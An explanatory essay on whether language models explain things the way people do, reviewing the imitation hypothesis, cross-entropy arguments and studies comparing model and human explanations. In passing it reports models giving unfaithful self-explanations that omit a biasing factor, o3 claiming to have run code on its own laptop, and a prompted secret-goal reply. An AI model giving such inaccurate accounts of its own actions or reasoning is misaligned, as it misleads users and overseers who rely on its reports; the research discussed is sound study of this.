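# Do language models explain things the way people do?

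## The hypothesis, and what human explanations are like

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their users constantly ask for explanations, such as why bread rises, why a line of code fails, or why a tenant might lose in court, and chatbots often add explanations nobody asked for. These explanations read much like ones written by a person. Both computer science and the psychology of explanation bear on how far the likeness goes and what a reader may conclude from it.

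The simplest answer is that language models should explain things the way people do, because they learn to continue text that was mostly written by people and often explains something. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) test this idea directly in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*. They write, "we hypothesise that LLMs [large language models] adopt common properties of human explanations". We can call this the imitation hypothesis. Most of the properties Kunz and Kuhlmann had in mind are considered faults by researchers on explainable AI: an explanation may name only some of the causes, lean on personal taste, add examples that played no part in reaching the answer, or support a wrong answer.

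### How a habit of explaining could get into a model

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training a language model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece the author actually wrote becomes more probable. The procedure repeats this across books, manuals, forum threads and web pages. Suppose a passage begins "The forest caught fire because". Human authors continue with lightning or a campfire and almost never with the oxygen in the air, although the forest could not have burned without it. To predict such passages well, a model has to rate lightning as likely and oxygen as unlikely. It learns to leave out oxygen in the same way it learns grammar, without anyone having to write down a rule.

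A base model has had only pretraining. It continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example requests with good answers, on the preferences of people or other models between competing answers, and on tasks such as mathematics where software can check the result. Kunz and Kuhlmann expect both stages to affect how a model explains things. Post-training may well counteract habits the model learned from the original text. If the people who compare answers prefer tidy explanations, training will reward those, whether or not people usually explain things that way.

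Training on checkable tasks also encourages reasoning traces. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes while working towards an answer, such as lines of arithmetic or a list of possibilities with reasons for rejecting each. Researchers first got models to write traces by asking for them, and found that this sometimes made the answers more accurate. Many current models write long traces without being asked.

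The imitation hypothesis makes a claim about resemblance and a claim about origin, which need different evidence. Resemblance requires that model explanations show the human properties about as often as human explanations do, and on the same sorts of question. The mere presence of a property can be weak evidence. For example, any explanation short enough to read leaves some causes out. It would be stronger evidence if models left out the *same* causes as people do, such as mentioning the lightning that started a fire but not the oxygen. The claim about origin is more plausible if a habit already appears in base models than if it appears only after post-training, which would count against the claim. Studying a finished assistant can't settle that question alone, and Kunz and Kuhlmann had only the outputs of GPT-4, a finished assistant whose training OpenAI has confirmed little about.

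### Four things that people call an explanation

The hypothesis may also hold for one kind of explanation but not another. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that a car won't start and its headlights are dim, and the chatbot might reply that the battery is flat.

The user might then ask why batteries fail in winter. The answer would explain something in the world, not the chatbot's own workings, and the user could check it against a textbook.

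Or the user might ask why the battery is the likely cause. The answer is now a justification: a weak battery cannot turn the engine over, and it also dims the lights. A mechanic could check this, and it would still be a good justification even if the model had picked the battery by luck.

Before replying, the model may have written a reasoning trace that covered the battery, the starter motor and the fuel. The nearest human equivalent is a think-aloud protocol, a record of what people say while solving a problem.

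Finally, the user might ask, "Why did you say it was the battery?" The model's reply is a self-explanation, meaning an account of its own behaviour. To check it, someone has to test the model or look inside it, since textbooks and mechanics can't help.

Human writing contains many accounts of car batteries and many justifications, but far fewer transcripts of people thinking aloud. It contains no first-hand record of what happened inside this particular model as it wrote the word "battery". By imitating human writing, a model could therefore learn to write accurately about cars but learn only how people talk about themselves. Readers may struggle to tell which kind of explanation they are getting, because "Why the battery?" can ask for a justification or a self-explanation, and the two answers may be identical.

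### What people do when they explain

The forest fire is an example from the psychologist Lombrozo (2006), in *The structure and function of explanations*. Someone who explains the fire by lightning picks one of many causes and conditions and treats the oxygen as background. This is selectivity, the property that researchers mention most. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the social science for computer scientists, concludes that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They settle on one or two causes, and their choice is biased. Kunz and Kuhlmann summarise the research as showing that people give priority to events that are recent, surprising, intentional or immoral. Their own example of selectivity is the claim that eating less beef helps the climate. Most listeners would accept methane from cattle as the explanation, and deforestation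 and land use would be fair additions. The electricity for the cattle fences is also a cause, strictly speaking, but nobody would mention it.

The causes people select for an explanation depend on what the listener had expected instead. Miller argues that people ask why an event P happened rather than some other event Q, which he calls the foil. Suppose a friend asks why Anna took the train. If the friend thought she would drive, "her car is at the garage" is the explanation. If the friend thought she would stay at home, the car is irrelevant and the explanation is "her sister is ill". Both answers are true, and the question is worded the same way in either case. People usually leave the foil unstated, so the person answering has to guess it, and a chatbot in effect has to do the same.

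People also leave out what they assume the listener knows. Kunz and Kuhlmann's example about a man named Bert, "He wears shorts because he is in Malta", works only if the listener knows that Malta is warm and that people dress lightly in warm places. People also add things that aren't strictly part of their reasoning. A person asked to divide 12 by 4 may answer 3 and describe a pizza cut into twelve pieces and shared among four people. The speaker probably remembered the answer without thinking of a pizza. The pizza is there to help the listener, and few listeners would call it dishonest.

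People also explain things by their purpose. Lombrozo reports that children very freely accept that pens are for writing and mountains are for climbing. Adults mostly keep such explanations for artefacts and for biological traits, where the function helped to bring the thing about, but they also attribute purposes to machines. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle did across fourteen short driving scenarios, and had 382 others rate the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to appeal to a purpose, the better the raters thought it, and this predicted their judgement of quality better than any other measure. Participants referred to the mental states of self-driving cars as often as to those of human drivers. Raters thought less of explanations in the form "if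 this had been different, that would have happened". This need not contradict Miller, because people can have a contrast in mind when they ask and still want a purpose in the answer. A chatbot that explains itself with "I wanted to be sure you were safe" gives the kind of reason that people like to hear, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to wanting.

None of this describes a single human way of explaining that a model could be measured against. As Kunz and Kuhlmann point out, an excuse for being late to dinner and a mathematical proof are both human explanations, but they have little in common. The explanations people give also depend on how the request is worded. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, compared the instructions researchers gave people when collecting their explanations as data for language software. One team asked for the most important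 words in a review that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked for *all* the words that reflected the reviewer's sentiment. Tan objects that the field calls all the results explanations, although a list of highlighted words gives evidence for a verdict without showing how the evidence leads to it.

### Simple explanations, complicated ones and shallow ones

In experiments, people tend to prefer simple and broad explanations. Lombrozo's review *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016) describes an experiment about a woman named Cheryl who has nausea, fatigue and a change in weight. She may be pregnant, or she may have a stomach virus and mononucleosis and have also stopped exercising. Participants strongly favoured pregnancy. They may simply have judged the odds well, since three unrelated causes seldom coincide, so later experimenters told participants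 how common each disease was. When a single disease and a pair of diseases were equally likely to have caused the symptoms, most people still chose the single disease, and the pair had to be ten times likelier before a majority preferred it. People also thought a disease was a better explanation if it accounted for three symptoms rather than one, even when they had been told that the patient had the disease.

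The preference for simpler explanations disappeared when the experimenters stated the probability of each explanation, and participants chose the likelier one instead. With everyday explanations, the preference may even reverse. Zemla and colleagues (2017) used explanations from Reddit and found that people preferred the more complex ones. In a follow-up experiment, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, participants preferred two causal mechanisms together to one alone.

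The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. The possible explanations for Cheryl's symptoms compete, so once we accept that she is pregnant, we no longer need a virus to explain them. But two mechanisms behind a social policy or a war can both be at work, and each may explain something the other does not. Lombrozo also reports studies in which adults preferred longer explanations, and others in which mostly irrelevant neuroscience made bad psychological explanations seem less bad to non-experts. So length and multiple causes do not by themselves make a chatbot's answer unlike the explanations people produce or enjoy. Its length may also lead people to rate it more highly than its content deserves.

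People tend to overestimate how well they can explain things, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, tried a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests this may be because people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts make it work.

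Keil (2006), in *Explanation and Understanding*, says that explanations are unavoidably incomplete and that people find the gaps hard to notice. The text that models learn from must be full of such gaps. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that a model may reproduce the style of these explanations without fully representing the concepts behind them. An explanation can also be fluent when the answer is wrong. They give the example of a person who calculates 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 as 11, because 0.5 and 0.5 make 1, and 1 and 10 make 11. The correct answer is 5.5, because the multiplication comes first, but the explanation is honest and clear and would convince someone who did not know that convention. People also misreport the reasons for their own choices, often without knowing it.

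### Convincing and accurate

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to its reader, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reports what caused the answer it explains. Kunz and Kuhlmann credit Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with a call to separate the two.

In the car example, the user asks why the chatbot said it was the battery, and it replies, "Because you mentioned that the headlights were dim." Any mechanic would accept that answer. But suppose the headlights had no influence, and the model would have blamed the battery in reply to any message about a car that won't start, because mentions of the battery so often follow that problem in its training text. The explanation would then be highly plausible but not faithful. Conversely, a complete printout of the model's calculations would be faithful, but no reader would find it convincing or even readable.

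Most of the human habits above make an explanation more plausible, that is, easier for a listener to follow and accept. This is harmless when someone explains a forest fire, because others can investigate the fire themselves. But in a self-explanation, the same habits may hide what matters. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that an explanation that leaves out a biased factor can give the false impression that the model is unbiased.

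### Four views

There are four views of model explanations. The one closest to the hypothesis is that models inherit human habits of explaining, including the faults. An opposing view is that their explanations are more polished than human ones. People who hold these two views disagree about whether post-training leaves the habits of the original text mostly in place or replaces them with what raters like.

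That is a dispute about what the text looks like. A more sceptical view is that models copy the form of an explanation without its source. A sentence that begins "I chose this because" would then look like a report, but the model would not be reporting anything. The sceptics and those who are impressed by a well-made explanation disagree about whether the process that produced the answer contributed at all to the explanation, and the quality of the writing cannot settle that.

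The remaining view is that models can learn to report on their own processing. This would be introspection in a modest sense, meaning that the internal states or processes being reported cause the report. Supporters of this view can agree with the sceptics that imitation alone does not create this causal link, but they think further training can.

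## The case that models inherit human ways of explaining

The argument for inheritance starts with the quantity that pretraining reduces, which is the model's average loss, or cross-entropy. At each point in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text the author wrote next. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it rises without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

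Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, split the expected loss into two parts. Suppose that human writers at some point in a text continue with word w with probability p(w), and that the model gives that word probability q(w). Then, adding up over all possible words:

Σ p(w) log [1/q(w)] = Σ p(w) log [1/p(w)] + Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

The left side is the expected cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the entropy of the human text, which no model can reduce. It is above zero because people in the same position write different things. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. It is never negative, and *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) proves that it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the human ones. So a model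 has the lowest possible loss when it matches human writers exactly.

The formula also applies to explanations. An explanation is a series of words, and its loss is the sum of the losses on those words. We can therefore treat complete explanations as the options and ask which ones a model should prefer.

### The cost of explaining more fully than people do

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of people who write about why Bert is wearing shorts mention the heat and 30% say that he always wears them. The remaining 10% give a full causal chain: Malta is hot at this time of year, bare skin loses heat more easily, and Bert dislikes being too warm. Each cell in the table gives the probability that one of three models assigns to an explanation, followed by that model's loss when a person writes that explanation. The losses use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats.

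| Explanation | Share among people | Matching model | Fuller explainer | Model that nearly always mentions heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 60% | 60% (0.51) | 10% (2.30) | 98% (0.02) |
| Habit | 30% | 30% (1.20) | 10% (2.30) | 1% (4.61) |
| Full causal chain | 10% | 10% (2.30) | 80% (0.22) | 1% (4.61) |
| Average loss | | 0.90 | 2.09 | 1.85 |

The averages weight each loss by how often people write that explanation. The matching model's 0.90 nats is the entropy of the human answers, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach. The fuller explainer averages 2.09 nats. The loss has no term for completeness or truth, so this model gets no credit for explanations that may well be the best of the three by the standards of explainable AI. Pretraining would lower the probability it gives the fullest explanation from 80% to the human rate of 10%.

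In the last column, a model that nearly always mentions the heat receives a large penalty whenever someone writes about habit. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching the variety of people's explanations, including the thorough ones that a minority give, and not just the most popular one.

Real models fall short of the ideal. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) attributes this to imperfect optimisation, limited data and limits on what a model can represent. To see how far short, we can use a formula that Arora and Goyal quote for a family of models called Chinchilla:

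loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of pieces of training text. Arora and Goyal interpret the 1.61 as the entropy of the text. For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the other two terms add up to about 0.25 nats, so its loss is fairly close to that entropy.

But that is an average over all text, and most text contains no explanations. If a choice like the one about Bert came up once in every thousand pieces, the fuller explainer's extra 1.20 nats would raise its average loss by only about 0.001. So a model could predict text very well overall and still explain things in its own way. We can use the formula to work out which way pretraining pushes a model's explanations, but not how far. We can't find that out from the text alone either, because, as Arora and Goyal point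 out, separating the entropy from the model's own error requires asking humans.

### How human faults would carry over

Kunz and Kuhlmann make this argument and cite *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) for support. McCoy and colleagues argue that we should predict a system's behaviour from the problem it developed to solve. For a language model, that problem is predicting the next word of Internet text. They set aside later training, which they conjecture shapes a model's basic nature less because it is much shorter.

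GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on tasks where probability should not matter, such as decoding a message in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Both models did much better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with a shift of 2, which is rare but no harder. When the correct answer for a shift of 2 was "Well, if they don't come, so be it", GPT-4 produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was a probable one, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

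None of McCoy and colleagues' eleven tasks involves writing an explanation; Kunz and Kuhlmann extend the finding to explanations. The extension is reasonable, because if a probable sentence can displace the correct one in a task with a single right answer, a stock explanation can presumably displace a correct but unusual one. For example, if a user's car won't start because a mouse chewed through a cable, a model may well give a dead battery as the cause. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for models, not that models can't give them, and they note that prompting a model to work step by step can improve its accuracy considerably.

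In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and others make a similar argument about models' explanations of their own answers. These explanations may be incomplete and unreliable because models learn from human explanations, which have the same faults. They make a separate argument from experiments in which models' explanations left out a bias in the prompt that had affected the answer.

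An example from Tan shows how the unreliability could carry over to models. In admissions decisions, people can use legitimate information to justify a preference that really rests on race. If a model were trained on files in which admissions officers favoured one group but cited grades and essays, it would have to learn both the preference and the stated reasons to predict the text. The model with the lowest loss would therefore make the biased decision and give the respectable reason, although nobody had trained it to conceal anything. The reasoning is the same as for Bert's shorts, and this is the most worrying consequence of the imitation hypothesis.

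*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) assumes that model explanations mimic human ones, and gives this as the reason that models' explanations tend to cite high-level concepts in the question as influences on the answer. The paper then measures whether those concepts influenced the answer.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on a blog run by Anthropic, which develops Claude, presents the most ambitious recent version of this case. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, post-training would preserve much of what the model inherited from people. The paper cites Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern in models' internal states that marks assistant-like behaviour. The same pattern exists in the corresponding base models, where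 it appears to represent helpful human characters.

Some mistakes don't fit this picture well. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is simulating a human-like character but can't do it well. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both human-like and strange behaviour can be put down to simulation, whether successful or failed. They say they are unsure how complete their account is.

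### Whose explanations?

The human distribution in the formula covers what people write and publish, but much of the psychology behind the hypothesis concerns conversation, where a listener can ask for more. Writers have to anticipate strangers' questions, so they may include steps they would skip when talking to a friend. Few writers have recorded everyday explanations, such as why a man wears shorts in Malta. A model could therefore match published text perfectly and still explain things differently from people in conversation.

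Published text comes from many kinds of people, including specialists, students and forum posters, and the prompt affects which of them a model resembles. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling the authors.

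The articles the network then generated kept the three groups separate. About 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the authors who believed everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify which kind of author had written it from the network's internal state, with 98% accuracy. Andreas also gives an example from a version of GPT-3. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected a bowling ball and a leaf to fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and then explained why this was wrong.

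In the worked example, the 10% who gave the full causal chain might all be writing physiology textbooks. After the opening of a textbook chapter on body temperature, 90% of human writers might give the full chain, and a model that matched them would nearly always do so too. Pretraining therefore penalises full explanations only in contexts where human writers usually leave steps out.

The variety of human writing also makes the hypothesis easier to defend than it should be. Almost any style of explanation appears somewhere in that writing, so a critic could hardly ever find a clearly inhuman one. A fair test has to compare the model with people writing in the same context.

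### The same words from a different process

The loss formula depends only on the model's probabilities, not on how the model computed them. Two models that both put 60% on the heat, 30% on habit and 10% on the full chain have the same loss, even though one might use something like knowledge of climate and comfort while the other might rely on how often "hot" appears near "shorts". Matching human text therefore does not require a human process, though pretraining may favour one process over another because it is easier to learn or works in more cases.

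Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that pretraining teaches a model to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. He compares the model to an actress who plays a person well enough to guess the person's mistakes. This does not show that she would make those mistakes herself. He adds that people spend hours or days writing some of the text that a model has to predict in a limited number of steps, so he would be surprised if models ended up thinking like humans.

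One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, while his title is about what the trained models are. The objection is fair, but it leaves open how the models produce their text, so it doesn't justify inferring human-like thought from human-like text. McCoy and colleagues, whom Kunz and Kuhlmann cite for the likeness to humans, conclude that researchers should treat language models as a distinct type of system and not evaluate them as if they were humans. Both positions can be right if the text is human-like but the models produce it differently than people do.

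Published text also omits much of the thinking behind it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed result of a longer train of thought. They used GPT-4o-mini to add the missing background and reasoning to mathematical web pages, and trained a small model on the result. This model solved 25.4% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 5.7% for a model trained on the original pages.

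This suggests that the omitted steps are useful, although GPT-4o-mini invented them and may have added some of its own mathematical skill. A model trained on step-by-step paraphrases scored 19.4%, so much of the gain did not depend on reconstructing an author's thoughts. A model that imitates published mathematics learns mainly how people present a solution and only partly how they found it.

### Questions about the model itself

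The argument is weakest for self-explanations, because human writing doesn't record how a particular model works. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, training to predict text favours whatever a writer would probably put next, which is often what a person would say about a similar choice.

Marks and colleagues collect cases where models describe themselves as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes when copying numbers from the screen. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

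These examples are easy to spot because software can't wear a blazer. The chatbot's reply about the dim headlights could come from the same source, but we couldn't tell from its wording.

The nearest case may not be human, because training text also includes science fiction and articles about AI. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training gave the model such a goal. A model can also learn from technical papers how language models work. It could then describe its own type of system correctly without knowing what led to a particular answer.

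### What the argument still predicts

Base models should show human selectivity most clearly, and the causes they select should change with the context. They should seldom mention oxygen when continuing a news report about a forest fire, but mention it far more often when continuing a chemistry lesson on combustion. If they named the same causes in both contexts, there would be good reason to doubt the hypothesis.

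Models should also do best where people often write the correct explanation, and should tend to give a more familiar, incorrect one where the correct one is rare. Misconceptions common in one kind of writing should appear when the prompt resembles that writing.

The argument predicts that models will explain themselves with reasons that would sound normal from a person, or from a fictional AI, in the same situation. It gives no reason to expect those explanations to be accurate. Kunz and Kuhlmann say the explanations are apparently not faithful to the process behind the answer, but their study could not establish this because the raters judged only the text of GPT-4's answers and could not see what caused them.

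Post-training makes the prediction for finished assistants less definite. Only a comparison with people can show how often an assistant leaves out causes, adds examples or defends a wrong answer.

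## Whether model explanations have the same properties as human ones

Kunz and Kuhlmann looked for properties of human explanations in GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions. A language model had written the instructions, which came from Alpaca, a dataset that developers use in post-training. To choose the 200, Kunz and Kuhlmann shuffled the dataset and kept instructions they thought could benefit from an explanation. They discarded 500 others, such as requests for poetry, unclear instructions and simple questions like who wrote *Harry Potter*.

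Three experts on language models read each instruction together with GPT-4's answer. They said whether the answer contained an explanation, and whether they would explain their own answer if a friend asked them the same question. If they found an explanation, they answered four more yes-or-no questions: whether it listed contributing factors, whether it included subjective or biased criteria, whether it included examples or other illustrations, and whether it was misleading, for instance because it argued for a wrong answer. The first of these four questions measured selectivity.

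### What the raters found

On average, the raters found an explanation in 64.3% of the answers and said they would have explained 62.5%. But the raters differed a lot. One would have explained 50.0% of the answers and another 74.5%. What GPT-4 explained overlapped only moderately with what a rater would have explained, with correlations of 0.48, 0.58 and 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

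The table below counts an answer only if at least two raters said yes. The last two columns cover only the answers with an explanation.

| Type of instruction | Instructions | GPT-4 explained | Raters would explain | Selective | Illustrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and lists | 92 | 80 | 78 | 64 of 81 | 63 of 81 |
| Classifying text | 29 | 11 | 12 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Coding | 27 | 17 | 12 | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
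| Mathematics | 26 | 19 | 11 | 4 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Grammar and language | 19 | 6 | 7 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All, including 7 others | 200 | 137 | 125 | 79 of 137 | 86 of 137 |

(The number of explained answers in three of the rows differs by one between the two tables in the original paper.)

For facts and lists, GPT-4 and the raters agree almost exactly on how often to explain. For mathematics and code, GPT-4 explained 36 of the 53 answers, while the raters would have explained 23. Most of the selective explanations come from facts and lists. In the other categories combined, 15 of 56 explanations were selective. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that this is because a mathematical or coding answer can often come with a complete line of reasoning, whereas an answer about nutrition or climate can't.

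Subjective and misleading explanations were rare. Two raters found a subjective element in one answer, which described learning to code as empowering and rewarding, as if everyone felt that way. No two raters called the same explanation misleading.

These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 61 selective explanations, 58 illustrative, 8 subjective and 1 misleading, also as counts on which at least two raters agreed. The version that Kunz and Kuhlmann published in workshop proceedings in June 2024 repeats both sets of numbers. The table is probably correct, because its rows add up and because they write a few lines later in the text that only one example was subjective. By the table, 58% of the explanations were selective and 63% illustrative, compared with 45% and 42% by the text. In both sets, selective and illustrative explanations were common, while subjective and misleading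 ones were rare.

### Wrong answers with confident explanations

The count of zero misleading explanations is less reliable than the other counts. One instruction asked for a search pattern that finds words with three consonants and one vowel. GPT-4's pattern finds such words only if the vowel comes last, but its explanation claimed that the pattern would find "milk", "help" and "desk". Only one of the three expert raters noticed the mistake, though the other two agreed once someone pointed it out. Those two may well have missed other errors, which would then be left out of the count because it requires two raters to agree.

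The questions were also easy. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that a language model wrote them, so they probably resemble familiar questions that models answer correctly. To check this, they made up a sum with less common numbers, 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54. The model answered 0.8117, but the correct value is about 0.742. When asked to explain, it wrote that the two fractions add to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117.

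Neither step is right. The fractions add up to about 0.202, and 0.7117 plus 0.54 is 1.2517. The model's steps don't lead to its answer of 0.8117, so its explanation doesn't help find the mistake. By contrast, when a person calculates 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 as 10 because they did the addition first, their steps do lead to their answer, and the explanation shows where they went wrong. This is a single example, though, and Kunz and Kuhlmann call it anecdotal.

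### What the study can support

The study shows that a finished assistant's explanations often list factors and give examples. Because it collected no human explanations, it can't show whether people do this as often. The 62.5% is what the raters predicted about themselves after seeing GPT-4's answer, and a good explanation there might well persuade a rater that the question needed one. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that a prediction is not a measurement, and suggest asking people the same questions and rating their answers.

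The measure of selectivity is also loose. Raters judged whether an explanation listed reasons that contribute to the answer, and were told that the list might be incomplete, so an explanation that named every factor would also have counted as selective. In one example, GPT-4 named three people who had contributed to robotics and listed some achievements of each. All three raters judged that it met this description, and Kunz and Kuhlmann reason that these people must have other achievements that GPT-4 left out. That is surely true, but it would be true of any list, so it doesn't show whether a person would have picked the same achievements.

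The study also cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Kunz and Kuhlmann attribute the common properties to imitation of human text and the shortage of subjective explanations to post-training, in which developers discourage bias. This may be right, but the same reasoning could explain any result, since it can attribute a property's presence to imitation and its absence to later training. Alpaca adds a complication because developers use its GPT-4 answers to train other models. Those models could learn from GPT-4, rather than from people, to explain with examples.

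### People and models explaining the same sentences

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) collects human and model explanations for the same 500 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. People often disagree for good reasons. If the first sentence is "A woman is carrying an open umbrella" and the second is "It is raining", one person may answer that the umbrella implies rain, and another that the question is open because she may be keeping off the sun.

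Four human experts had already labelled these pairs and explained their labels. Zuo and colleagues had four assistants write explanations for the same pairs: a small and a large model from each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The researchers then measured how similar two explanations of the same label were by comparing sequences of three words, sequences of three grammatical categories, and a numerical representation of meaning. Higher numbers in the table mean greater similarity.

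| Explanations compared | Words | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.529 |
| Llama 70B with human | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.515 |
| Qwen 72B with human | 0.023 | 0.125 | 0.502 |
| Llama 8B with human | 0.020 | 0.116 | 0.450 |
| Qwen 7B with human | 0.015 | 0.101 | 0.469 |
| Llama 70B with itself | 0.030 | 0.201 | 0.595 |
| Qwen 72B with itself | 0.023 | 0.188 | 0.578 |

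On every measure, model explanations were less similar to human explanations than human explanations were to each other. But the two large models seem to have given much the same reasons as people in different words. Their explanations shared about half as many word sequences with human explanations as human explanations shared with each other, while the difference in meaning was only 0.014 for Llama 70B and 0.027 for Qwen 72B. Zuo and colleagues conclude that model explanations still differ considerably from human ones, particularly in grammar and meaning, which seems too strong for these two models.

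The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Human explanations can be compared with each other only when at least two people explained the same label, whereas a model's explanation can be compared with a single human one. Labels that several people chose may have more obvious reasons.

The last two rows show that each large model's explanations of a label were closer in meaning to each other than human explanations were, even though Zuo and colleagues had told the models to write distinct explanations and not to repeat themselves. Matching human text includes matching its variety, as the example of Bert's shorts showed, and these assistants fell short of human variety.

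The models also justified more labels than people did, averaging between 2.87 and 3 of the three possible labels for each pair, compared with 1.76 for people. The human experts had accepted only about half of the labels that the models justified. But the comparison was not fair, because the experts explained labels they had chosen themselves, while the prompt asked the models about every label in turn. The models were allowed to decline when a label had no reasonable justification, but they hardly ever did.

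*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models wrote logically consistent explanations equally often for correct and incorrect answers. The explanations for incorrect answers used more premises and contained more hedging. People defending a weak case might do the same, but without data from people on the same task, we can't say how human this pattern is.

### Explaining odd situations

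Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) also had people and a model explain the same material in *Multimodal UNcommonsense*. The study used 1,015 situations, each pairing a picture with an outcome to explain. GPT-4o explained all of them, and 26 graduate students explained 299. In one situation, the picture showed a blue backpack on a bench, and the outcome was that the police had arrested someone. A human participant wrote that somebody had hidden drugs in the bag while its owner was in the restroom. Other situations paired a strange picture with an ordinary outcome, such as blackened bananas and someone enjoying banana bread.

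GPT-4o wrote longer explanations than people in one task and shorter ones in another. When an ordinary picture had a strange outcome, GPT-4o's explanations averaged 44.5 tokens and people's averaged 16.3. When a strange picture had an ordinary outcome, GPT-4o's averaged 25.1 tokens and people's averaged 32.0. GPT-4o's explanations also varied far less in length in the second task, with a standard deviation of 4.4, compared with 38.5 for people. People used more varied wording than GPT-4o in that task, but less varied wording in the first.

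GPT-4o also rated how specific the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5, giving its own an average of 3.46 and the human ones 2.29. We should be careful with this result because *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) had models judge one another's explanations and found that each model tended to prefer its own. GPT-4o had also invented the situations, which may have made them easier for it to explain.

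### Guessing what the questioner had expected

*Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested whether models and people guess the same foil, or expected alternative, when a why-question doesn't state it.

In one story, Sally and Frank both want cooler air, the air outside is cooler than the air inside, and the air conditioning would work better than an open window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. The questioner may want to know why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. There were five such scenarios with three versions each, fifteen stories in total.

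About 50 people chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about the same size saw the same stories. One group said what could happen next, another said which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third said what could have happened instead. The third group's answers predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. People seem to use the event itself as a clue. Once they know that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she was hot and willing to act, so the obvious question is why she didn't use the air conditioning.

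Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four models, 50 times per story. Llama 70B's most frequent choice of foil matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of the 15 stories. GPT-5.2's matched in 10, Mistral 7B's in 6 and Qwen 7B's in 5. With three options, guessing would match in about 5 stories, so the two small models did little or no better than chance.

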